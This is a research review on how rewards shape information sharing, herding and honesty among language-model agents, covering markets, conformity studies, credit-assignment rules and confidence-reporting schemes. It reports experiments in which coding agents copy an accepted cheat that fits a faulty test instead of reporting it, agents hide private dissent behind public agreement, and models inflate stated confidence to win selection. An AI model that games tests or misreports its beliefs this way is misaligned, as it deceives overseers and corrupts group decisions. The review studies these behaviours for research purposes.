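The agents wrote private notes, and in some markets they could also post public comments. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average shorter than the notes, which Galanis interprets as hoarding information. Length is a crude measure, since an agent may write more when working something out. Galanis also used a language model to judge how much each comment revealed about the agent's signal. Agents revealed little at first and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

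The agents' reticence looks more like an imitation of how traders behave than a calculated response to the payoff. A careful strategist would withhold information until its own last trade, when honesty no longer carries a penalty. These agents became more open in rounds 3 and 6, even when the market had nine rounds, and then became guarded again. Telling them to maximise their profit over all future rounds, instead of only the current one, made no difference. The experiment had no team payoff, so it can't show whether the same agents would have been more open if they were rewarded as a team.

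Malenfant varied an agent's share of a fixed team reward within one design. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both switched to uncovering a hazard near the point where their share made it worthwhile. But Claude Opus 4.8 still uncovered the hazard in 46% of the cases where the effort left it worse off. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

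Such results can depend heavily on the setting, and a designer who saw only one of Fable 5's results would misjudge how it responds to incentives. With scripted partners, Fable 5 made the effort almost regardless of its share. In the full game, where it played with another copy of itself, it made the effort 56% of the time when uncovering a hazard carried no direct charge, but only 6% of the time when the charge was 0.15.

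Malenfant's agents had to give something up to obtain the fact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that payoffs affect whether some models will look for information on another's behalf, which is the free-riding problem. It is weaker evidence of whether an agent will pass on something it already knows.

Other experiments change the wording of the prompt but not the payoffs. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 agents told to be very cooperative reached 24% accuracy, almost the same as in an ordinary discussion. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the other players as teammates in one prompt and as competitors in another, but its agents choose how many tokens to put into a shared pot and have no evidence to share.

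A small change to the free-sharing game could supply the missing comparison. Its designers could remove the instruction to cooperate and pay each agent its own revenue, its revenue minus the others' average, or the whole group's revenue. If payoffs drive withholding, agents should answer the fewest requests when paid relative to the others and the most when paid the group's revenue. Researchers would need to compare each model's answer rate across the three payment rules, since models differ even under identical rules, with GPT-5-mini answering 45% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4 answering 88%.

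## Do language-model agents herd, and does the reward change it?

Language-model agents often end a discussion with the same answer, but that alone doesn't show that they herded, because an agent may have had a good reason to change its answer or may have changed it without any influence from the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these cases. Five GPT-4o agents first answered multiple-choice exam questions on their own. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: after a request to reconsider, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

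In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer even when it saw nothing from the others. This rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Counting every change during a discussion as conformity would therefore include a lot of ordinary instability.

That left 3,277 cases in which the agent's answer was stable without outside influence. In 960 of these (29%), the agent adopted another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. It went from wrong to right 349 times, from right to wrong 295 times and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. When a right answer was available to follow, wrong agents adopted it 33% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time, after adjusting for how many agents shared the original answer. But about half of the wrong agents with stable answers had nobody right to follow. The majority vote was equally accurate,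 at 77.35%, whether agents reconsidered alone or read each other's full reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also prompted the fifth of agents most likely to follow others to be more independent. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A reward that penalised agents for moving towards each other could also discourage helpful changes, since it wouldn't distinguish persuasion from herding.

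Models also conform more when they are less reliable, as an agent rewarded for its own accuracy should. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the models that solved at least 70% of the tasks when working alone conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's experiments. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks.

### Cascades without a reward

Theory predicts cascades when agents see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested for cascades with 168,480 agents and 48 newly written songs. Each agent saw the song titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

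For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these groups, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

The groups that saw the counts moved far from the independent ranking, and in different directions. In an earlier experiment, the Music Lab, people chose unfamiliar songs to download. On average, the models diverged from independent choices about nine times as much as those people did when the song order was random, and four times as much when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

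Human groups also recovered from cascades more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, choices matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement.

The comparison with people is rough, because people heard real music while the models read lyrics. There was also no right answer about which songs were best, so following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake. Part of the effect came from the limit of four songs, since an agent couldn't recommend a song it hadn't opened. Raising the limit to 12 reduced the divergence but didn't remove it.

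The agents had no incentive to match others or to be accurate, so their herding came from the information they saw and their existing tendencies. Models that reason before answering herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far when songs were listed in random order and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first.

### When a right minority can win

Mansuri and colleagues ask when a discussion can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. Their mathematical model has four behaviours:

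1. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability $c$.
2. An agent that has done so adopts that answer privately with probability $a$.
3. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it when others disagree. The probability is $\rho$ if everyone it sees disagrees, and proportionally lower if only some do.
4. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability $r$.

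Suppose 100 agents out of 10,000 have the right answer, with $c = 0.4$, $a = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$. Of the 100, 40 state the majority's answer, and 8 of those come to believe it. The other 60 state the right answer. Everyone they see disagrees, so 30 of them reconsider, and 6 of those end up wrong.

The 60 right answers also influence agents that were wrong. Each one wins over an average of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ agents, or 24 in total. Ignoring the one-round delay before others respond, the number of right agents becomes

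$$100 - 8 - 6 + 24 = 110.$$

The minority grows, and keeps growing as long as it is small. If $a$ were 0.6 instead of 0.2, 24 silent agents rather than 8 would adopt the wrong answer, and the minority would shrink to 94 even though the same number of agents spoke up.

In general, each right agent that speaks up wins over $\rho r$ others and has a probability $\rho(1-r)$ of changing to a wrong answer itself. The difference is the net correction rate, $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$. The minority grows when the correction from agents that speak up exceeds the loss from agents that don't:

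$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a.$$

Solving for $c$ gives the critical rate

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.3, so $c^*$ is 0.6 when $a = 0.2$ and one third when $a = 0.6$. The actual rate of 0.4 lies between these values, so the minority grows in one case and shrinks in the other.

If agents never adopt the answers they state insincerely, $a$ is zero and $c^*$ is 1, so hidden dissent alone can't keep a group on a wrong answer permanently as long as agents sometimes voice their disagreement. The threshold applies only to recovery from a wrong majority. A group that already agrees on the right answer stays there at any level of conformity, provided $\gamma$ is positive.

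A reward for stating one's private answer would lower $c$, but it wouldn't help an agent that has already adopted the majority's answer privately.

### Public and private answers

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models, mainly in a task where five agents chose between two job candidates. Most agents started with four findings in favour of the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, but the pooled findings favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could share one private finding. The researchers asked for its private answer in a separate query.

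The rate $c$ is the share of rounds in which an agent publicly stated the visible majority's answer, counting only rounds where its previous private answer differed from that majority. The rate $a$ is the share of those public switches in which the agent's new private answer also matched the majority's. So $c$ includes some agents persuaded by new evidence, as well as those hiding dissent.

The researchers compared an honesty instruction, no extra instruction and a cohesion instruction. The honesty instruction said that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement, and the cohesion instruction told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong. Agents stated the majority's answer more often as the pressure to agree increased. Discussion also improved accuracy less as $c$ rose relative to $c^*$. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench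 and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

To test whether public conformity caused the smaller gains, the researchers replaced agents' public answers in four models. Replacing them with the visible majority's answer ($c = 1$) nearly removed the benefit of discussion. Replacing them with each agent's private answer ($c = 0$) helped only GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

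All six models tested gained more from discussion with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting in the one model that didn't allow it to be off. This did not consistently change how often agents publicly joined the majority, but those that did were generally less likely to adopt its answer privately, and net correction was higher. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own answer and omit those that contradicted it. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often but used it less well.

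This doesn't contradict the song experiment, in which reasoning models herded less. That experiment compared different models, and the reasoning ones were generally more capable, while Mansuri and colleagues changed the reasoning setting within the same model. Their reasoning models also publicly joined the majority less often than the others, but when they did, their private answers usually changed too.

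The threshold is better at ranking teams than at predicting how often they recover from a wrong majority. It underestimates recovery because the mathematical model doesn't allow new facts to change the discussion. The third behaviour also fits the evidence poorly. When the researchers shuffled the amount of dissent in the transcripts, reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings.

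### What remains inside an agent that gives in

An agent whose private answer matches the majority may still hold a trace of its original view. *Silent Dissent* looked for this trace using questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, to name the country where someone was born, a model may first work out the city. An agent answered correctly, then three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again.

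The researchers decoded the model's internal activity just before the second answer. They measured how often the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated fact. The table shows this score for agents that gave in, both when they could see their own earlier answer and when it was hidden.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
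|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All four models could therefore still represent the original fact while stating the majority's answer, though this doesn't mean that they believed the fact. Pushing the internal activity towards the original fact restored the right answer in up to 41% of the Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in and 19% of the Qwen3.6-27B agents, compared with 8% and 9% when the push was towards an unrelated fact. It had no clear effect in the other two models.

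When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on these internal traces was no more accurate after the first round than a vote based on the copies' stated answers.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it raised conformity by 81 percentage points, with no change in incentives. An experiment that compares rewards therefore needs to show agents the same parts of their own history under each reward.

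### Copying an accepted shortcut

Agents can also copy each other's methods. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit specific tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by making its program return the faulty test's expected answer.

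Teams shared a record of earlier programs, in which an automatic checker labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so some problems may have led to more cheating regardless of the record. Vaid therefore also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

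| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the difference between developers may depend on the setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding agents received programs from models trained to cheat. As Vaid notes, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

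An accepted cheat shows other agents how to pass the test and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

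Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating most before the checker had accepted anything. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

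Copying the cheat instead of reporting that the test is wrong is a form of herding, because the group loses evidence of the fault. It can happen without a team reward, since the checker accepted or rejected each agent's program separately, much like an individual accuracy reward based on a wrong answer key.

The rule for acceptance also affected agents that worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this. A stated criterion for success can therefore change behaviour even when the agent receives no reward. The experiment doesn't show what training on that criterion would do, because Vaid used released models without changing their weights.

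### What happens when agents expect to gain by agreeing?

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, told agents they would earn money for agreeing. Thirty-six agents in a network had up to 50 rounds to settle on red or blue. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If everyone agreed, each agent would earn £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other. Otherwise, no agent would earn anything.

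Yielding is often the best choice in this game. Suppose the network will agree on the other colour with probability $y$ if an agent yields, and on its preferred colour with probability $s$ if it holds out. Holding out pays only when

$$0.20\,s > 0.15\,y,$$

or when $s$ is more than three quarters of $y$.

Even so, six open models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 129 of 180 (71%). People in similar experiments succeeded 18% to 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol held out against its neighbours less often than the open models and told them more about the colours elsewhere in the network.

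Following a local majority didn't always lead to agreement. In a network of nine tight groups of four, GPT-5.6 Sol agents never reached agreement without messages. An agent could match most of its neighbours while the next group stayed on the other colour. When neighbours could exchange messages, the agents reached agreement in 18 of 30 games.

Telling agents that they will be rewarded for agreeing therefore doesn't guarantee that they agree. But Jones and colleagues used the same payments in every game, so their results don't show how much the payments contributed to the agreement they observed. The experiment also measures coordination rather than herding, because neither colour was right and an agent that switched didn't discard evidence about the truth.

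Stated personal gains can also backfire. In an auditing task from *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a message pressed the agent to change an estimate. Adding a hint about career benefits never made the agent yield more. Compared with a neutral addition of similar form, the hint reduced movement in the requested direction by 5.8 points on average. It also made the agent 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter. The hint resembled a bribe, which models may recognise and resist, so agents might respond differently to an openly stated team bonus.

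The cohesion instruction used by Mansuri and colleagues told agents to defer to the group and said that their evaluation depended on cohesion as well as correctness. Its effect could have come from the order or from the stated incentive, and the agents received no score afterward. To separate the two, researchers would have to state the evaluation rule without telling agents how to behave.

### Habits from earlier training

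*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models conformed more when their votes were public. Making a vote public wouldn't by itself change the answer of an agent that aimed only to be right, so the public setting may trigger a habit of agreeing, as it can in people.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, attribute this kind of behavior to training on human preferences, which can reward a model for agreeing with users. In their experiment, teams of ten small models answered difficult mathematics and science questions. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, the team's vote missed the right answer on about 32% of questions even though at least one agent had produced it. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent correct its own work alone, and was no more accurate.

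Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test that explanation by comparing models with and without preference training. If it is right, agents can herd because of a reward they received earlier, during preference training, when they were responding to users.

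## Can agents be paid for the information they add?

With a team reward, an agent that did nothing useful still receives the full amount. If agents are instead rewarded separately for their own accuracy, they get nothing for making their teammates more accurate. A contribution reward tries to fix both problems by rewarding each agent for the difference it made. This is stricter than the sharing bonus that nearly tripled o3's output, because agents earned that bonus for every piece of information they sent, whether or not it was needed.

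An agent's contribution is easiest to measure when the designer eventually learns the right answer. Otherwise, the designer can only score each agent's report by comparing it with the other agents' reports. This method, called peer prediction, makes it possible for agents to collude.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The simplest contribution reward is the difference reward, $G - G_{-i}$, where $G_{-i}$ is the team's result without the agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, wanted rewards that would make a large collection of learning programs do well as a whole. Subtracting a term works as long as the agent can't affect that term. In the two-agent example, agent 1's evidence raises the pair's average accuracy from 0.65 to 0.70, and $G_{-i}$ is 0.65 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's gain from sharing is therefore

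$$(0.70 - 0.65) - (0.65 - 0.65) = 0.70 - 0.65 = 0.05.$$

The subtracted term cancels, so agent 1 gains exactly what the team gains. A team reward gives agent 1 the same incentive, but with more noise. For example, if agent 2 would have got a question right anyway, agent 1 still receives a team reward, while its difference reward is zero.

Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a problem in which each agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. The bar is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded, so the total enjoyment on a night with $x$ visitors is $x e^{-x/c}$. If $c$ is 3, three visitors produce a total of 1.10 and four produce 1.05. The fourth visitor's difference reward is therefore −0.05, which discourages it from choosing that night. An equal share of that night's enjoyment would be 0.26, which would encourage it to stay. This visitor also lowers the total over all seven nights by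 0.05, but the other agents' choices change that total much more.

Agents that learned from the team's total reward did adequately in small groups but worse as the group grew. Performance declined much less with difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which motivate people better in a small company, where employees can see how their own work affects the share price.

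The choice of baseline affects how noisy the reward is without changing the incentive. Agents learned best when the designers compared each visit with an average one, spread evenly over the week. Comparing it with staying at home worked fairly well, but comparing it with attending every night worked badly when agents attended only one night.

In a conversation, the other agents react to what an agent says, which makes "without the agent's action" harder to define. Suppose agent 1's message persuades agent 2 to switch from A to B, the right answer. If the designer deletes the message from the transcript but keeps agent 2's answer, the team is right with or without agent 1, so agent 1 earns nothing for persuading it. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by comparing two expectations:

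$$E[G \mid \text{messages up to and including the agent's}] - E[G \mid \text{messages before it}].$$

Both average over what later agents would do, so an agent gets credit for changing their answers.

### How Groves's payments are related

Groves arrived at a similar formula while working on the problem of dishonest managers. Each manager keeps their own unit's payoff and receives the others' expected payoff, minus an amount that their own message can't change. A natural choice for that amount, proposed by Edward Clarke in 1971, is the most the others could have had if the manager had been absent.

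In the earlier example, a coordinator has one slot of computing time, worth 3 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. If agent 1 honestly reports 3, agent 2 gets the slot. Agent 1 then receives 5, the slot's value to agent 2, and pays the Clarke charge of 5, for a total of 0. If agent 1 claims 6, it gets a slot worth 3 to it and still pays 5, for a total of −2. These totals are also difference rewards, because each equals the slot's true value to the agent that gets it minus 5, the best result without agent 1.

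This no longer holds if the designer calculates the difference reward carelessly, for example by removing agent 1 from the finished schedule without offering the slot to anyone else.

| Agent 1's reward | If it reports 3 | If it claims 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer reallocates the slot without agent 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Designer leaves agent 1's slot empty | 5 − 5 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

In the bottom row, agent 1 earns 3 by taking the slot from an agent that needed it more. The subtracted term now depends on agent 1's own claim, so the alignment no longer holds.

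Groves's proof also assumes that one manager's private observation reveals nothing about another's. This assumption fails when agents have evidence on the same question, because if one agent has evidence for an answer, the others are more likely to have evidence for it too. A designer who eventually learns the answer can avoid the problem by basing payments on the actual result instead of an estimate calculated from the agents' messages.

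### Paying for each change in the group's probability

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed a scheme that needs no reruns. The group keeps one public probability, which any agent can change. Once the answer is known, each agent receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced. With the logarithmic score, an agent that moves the probability of the true answer from $p$ to $q$ earns

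$$\log_2 \frac{q}{p} \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the probability of the true answer starts at 0.5. Agent 1 raises it to 0.7 and agent 2 to 0.8.

- Agent 1 earns log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.485 bits.
- Agent 2 earns log₂(0.8/0.7) = 0.193 bits.
- Together they earn log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits, which is the group's total gain.

If the other answer turns out to be true, agent 1 loses 0.737 bits and agent 2 loses 0.585. An agent speaking for the last time does best by stating its true belief, because it can't change the score it replaces. When the agents' rewards are added together, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, the total reward can't exceed one bit, however many agents take part.

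The scheme also prevents the cascades that can form when agents see only each other's answers. In the earlier example with signals that are right 70% of the time, an agent with a B signal hides it by answering A after two others have revealed A signals. Under Hanson's rule, the agent earns nothing if it leaves the group's probability for A at about 0.84. It expects to earn about 0.1 bits if it lowers the probability to 0.70, which reveals its signal to everyone after it.

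Hanson cites evidence that ordinary betting markets gather information well when the traders are people. Markets run inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But the language models Galanis studied, which traded under a logarithmic rule like this one, were slow to reveal their signals in public comments.

### When it pays to speak last

The market scoring rule rewards an agent for the immediate change in the probability, but some evidence doesn't change the probability until another agent adds more evidence. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the answer is yes if the bits match. Before either agent speaks, the probability of yes is 0.5.

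If agent 1 reveals its bit first, the probability of the correct answer stays at 0.5, so agent 1 earns log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. Agent 2 now knows the answer, raises that probability to 1 and earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Each agent would therefore rather speak second. If both spoke at once and split the 1-bit reward, each would earn ½ bit, but an agent would still earn more by waiting if the other spoke. If both keep waiting, the question goes unanswered.

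The total payment is fixed once all the evidence is out, so one agent can earn more only if the other earns less. In that respect the market scoring rule works like a relative reward, even though neither agent's payment is explicitly based on the other's performance.

Two other ways of dividing credit ignore who spoke first. Leave-one-out credit is a difference reward calculated by removing one agent's evidence after everyone has spoken. Shapley credit is the average of what an agent adds across every possible speaking order. In the two-bit example, there are two orders. Agent 1 adds nothing when it speaks first and one bit when it speaks second, so its Shapley credit is ½ bit.

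The table compares these rules on the two bits and on a case where both agents have the same decisive document. In each case, the team gains one bit in total.

| Reward in bits | Two bits that must match | Two copies of one document |
|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule | 0 for speaking first, 1 for speaking second | 1 for speaking first, 0 for speaking second |
| Leave-one-out | 1 each | 0 each |
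| Shapley | ½ each | ½ each |
| Team reward | 1 each | 1 each |

Neither leave-one-out nor Shapley credit gives an agent a reason to delay sending its bit, because both bits earn the same credit in either order. When both agents send copies of the same document, leave-one-out gives the right incentive, although it may look unfair that neither earns anything when the document settled the question. Agent 1's copy adds nothing if agent 2 has already sent its own, and earns a full bit of credit if agent 2 hasn't.

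Shapley credit always adds up to the team's gain, which makes it attractive when a fixed budget has to cover the payments, but it weakens the incentive to share. Suppose agent 2 has revealed its bit, and agent 1 would incur a penalty of 0.6 for revealing its own, perhaps for the computation needed to find it. The team would gain 1, but agent 1 would receive only ½ and so would stay silent. Holmström identified this problem for any rule that divides the whole output among the members. Shapley credit also rewards waste, since an agent that sends a second copy of the document takes ½ from the agent that sent the first.

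Shapley credit also requires more computation. With ten agents, the designer has to know how well each of the 1,024 possible subsets would perform, while leave-one-out needs only 11 results.

Deshmukh and colleagues' method also gives credit for speaking first. Suppose agent 1 reveals its bit half the time, and agent 2 always completes the answer when it can. Before agent 1 acts, the team has a 75% chance of being right. Revealing the bit raises this to 100%, for a credit of +0.25, and staying silent lowers it to 50%, for a credit of −0.25. Unlike Hanson's rule, the method compares expected final results rather than current probabilities.

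Estimating those expectations is harder. Deshmukh and colleagues' basic version models the team's reward as a sum of separate contributions, so it can't capture the value of two facts that matter only together. They added terms for pairs of agents and tested them on a game much like this one.

### Substitutes and complements

Most evidence falls between the two bits and the two copies. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) worked out when strategic agents in a market like Hanson's immediately reveal what they know and when they wait.

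Let $V(A)$ be the expected score of someone who knows evidence $A$ and uses it as well as possible. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For substitutes,

$$V(A', B) - V(A') \ge V(A, B) - V(A)$$

whenever $A'$ contains less information than $A$. The inequality is reversed for complements.

Suppose agent 1 speaks, then agent 2, then agent 1 again. By the end, they have revealed all the evidence, so their combined reward is fixed. Agent 1 therefore does best by making agent 2's contribution as small as possible. It does this by revealing everything at the start if the evidence is substitutable, or by saying nothing until agent 2 has spoken if the evidence is complementary.

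In the original two-agent example, the two agents' evidence is a pair of substitutes, so each piece is worth less once the other is known. Agent 2's evidence, which is right 60% of the time, is worth 0.029 bits alone but only 0.024 after agent 1's. Their combined evidence is worth 0.143 bits. Agent 1's expected reward is therefore 0.119 bits if it speaks immediately and 0.114 if it waits until after agent 2. The same reasoning applies whenever the agents' errors are independent and the score is logarithmic.

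Chen and Waggoner proved that if the evidence is strongly substitutable, agents reveal it as early as possible in every equilibrium. If it is strongly complementary, agents delay as long as possible in every equilibrium that remains reasonable after unexpected moves. When either condition fails, there is some order of turns for which the corresponding behavior is not an equilibrium.

"Strongly" means that the inequality must also hold for parts of the evidence and for noisy versions of it. An example from Chen and Waggoner shows why this is needed. Each agent has a copy of the same fact and one of the two bits. If the fact matters slightly more than whether the bits match, the two bundles look like substitutes. But an agent can announce the fact before the other does and keep its bit for later. In a transcript, that agent would seem prompt and cooperative even though it was withholding its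 bit.

The theorems also require that different evidence leads to different probabilities, so that others can infer the evidence from a report. The two random bits don't meet this condition, because an agent that can state only a probability would honestly say 0.5 whichever bit it held, so the other agent would learn nothing. The earlier argument about waiting works because agents that communicate in language can send the bit itself.

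A designer can't always solve the problem by choosing a different scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner show that some evidence isn't substitutable under any useful choice of decision or score. The two bits are an example, because the first one leaves the probability unchanged, so any reward based on that change must be zero. Chen and Waggoner also show that, apart from trivial cases, no evidence is substitutable for every decision.

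This is a serious limitation for hidden profiles. In the evacuation task, the river's height matters because a dam is about to release water, and neither fact alone rules out the bridge. An agent rewarded for the immediate change in the group's probability would have a reason to hold back its fact until another agent mentioned the matching one. The training method that values a message in bits per teammate could create the same incentive, because it also measures what a message adds to what the listener already knows.

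Requiring every agent to submit its evidence at the same moment removes much of the problem, because none can wait to hear the others. The designer can then use leave-one-out or Shapley credit, which don't depend on the order of submission. The problem is worse when agents choose when to speak. Chen and Waggoner apply their result to a question-and-answer forum where each person posts once and the reward goes to the answer that makes the accumulated information good enough. People with complementary information do best to post late.

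### When confidence decides who is heard

A coordinator with limited time may read only the answers from the most confident agents. This gives agents a reason to exaggerate their confidence, even under a proper scoring rule. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called Audited Pivot Scoring.

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a probability $q$ of being right but states $q + d$. If a Brier score with weight $\eta$ is part of its reward, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by $\eta d^2$. If the exaggeration also wins it a place worth $b$, it gains overall when

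$$b > \eta d^2.$$

The penalty shrinks quickly as the exaggeration gets smaller, but the place is worth the same to an agent that barely wins it. With $\eta = 1$, an agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 to reach the cutoff loses only 0.01. Increasing $\eta$ narrows the range in which exaggerating benefits an agent but never eliminates it, because some agent may still be just below the cutoff.

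Audited Pivot Scoring changes the agent's reward in four ways:

1. It subtracts the benefit of winning a place.
2. If the agent wins a place, it adds the value of its answer, provided a check finds the answer right.
3. It subtracts Clarke's charge, which is what the other agents lose because this one took part.
4. It adds a proper score for the stated confidence.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 to whoever wins it, and a right answer is also worth 1 to the coordinator. Agent 1 believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and agent 2 honestly reports 70%. The table shows what agent 1 gains on average by claiming 71% when $\eta = 1$.

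| Reward | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|
| Place only | +1.000 |
| Place and proper score | +0.988 |
| Proper score, with the benefit of the place subtracted | −0.012 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | −0.112 |

In the last row, agent 1 expects 0.6 for its answer but pays 0.7 for displacing agent 2, and it also loses 0.012 on the proper score. The simpler scheme in the third row, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, already makes honesty the best choice. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their scheme is needed for honesty when agents calculate perfectly. Its advantage is that it raises the penalty for mistakes that displace a better agent.

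### Do language models exaggerate?

Zhou and colleagues tested the incentive with 200 web-search queries. Six agents, two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on each query. The researchers fixed every agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked each agent to state its confidence again under different payoffs. One group of requests mentioned no stakes, to measure how much answers change just because a model answers twice.

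| Stated payoff | Average rise in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that claimed enough to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Place only | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Place and proper score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

This is clear evidence that a payoff stated in the prompt can change what models report, without any training. The proper score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of the agents below the cutoff still inflated their claims enough to pass it.

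The models exaggerated less than the payoffs justified. In these experiments a place was worth 1 and $\eta$ was also 1, so any exaggeration that won a place was profitable. In a separate test, a tool showed the models the expected reward for each confidence they could state, and the share passing the cutoff under the proper score rose to 75.3%. The models in the first test may therefore have exaggerated less partly because they hadn't worked out the payoffs, and training on the same reward could make them exaggerate more.

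With the same tool, only 0.8% of agents below the cutoff passed it under Audited Pivot Scoring, and 2.1% under Boutilier's scheme. But the honest report had the highest reward in the tool's table, so a model only had to choose the largest number. The researchers did not test whether models would be honest under the full scheme if they had to work out its four parts themselves.

Boutilier's scheme did better on another measure, producing the same choice of agents as fully honest reports on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for Audited Pivot Scoring. Audited Pivot Scoring's advantage appeared in simulations where a program chose each report using slightly wrong estimates of the rewards. At one level of error, these errors changed which agents won places, or their order, in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% under Boutilier's scheme.

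Zhou and colleagues also simulated 50 database failures in which six specialist agents competed to have their diagnosis examined. Success rose from 62.7% with the ordinary proper score to 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring. A program again chose the reports, so these figures show how much honest confidence could help, not how models would behave. A leave-one-out reward reached 82.7%, although it matched the honest choice of agents in only 19.3% of cases.

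### What the scheme assumes

The designer must know exactly how much an agent gains by winning a place. When the designer's estimate of this gain was off by 5%, Audited Pivot Scoring chose the agents it would have chosen under honest reporting 46.5% of the time, and Boutilier's scheme did so about 15% of the time, down from 100% for both. The gain may be easy to work out for a trained agent, because the designer sets its reward. It is harder to work out if earlier training also taught the model to make its answers sound convincing, because the formula doesn't include that habit.

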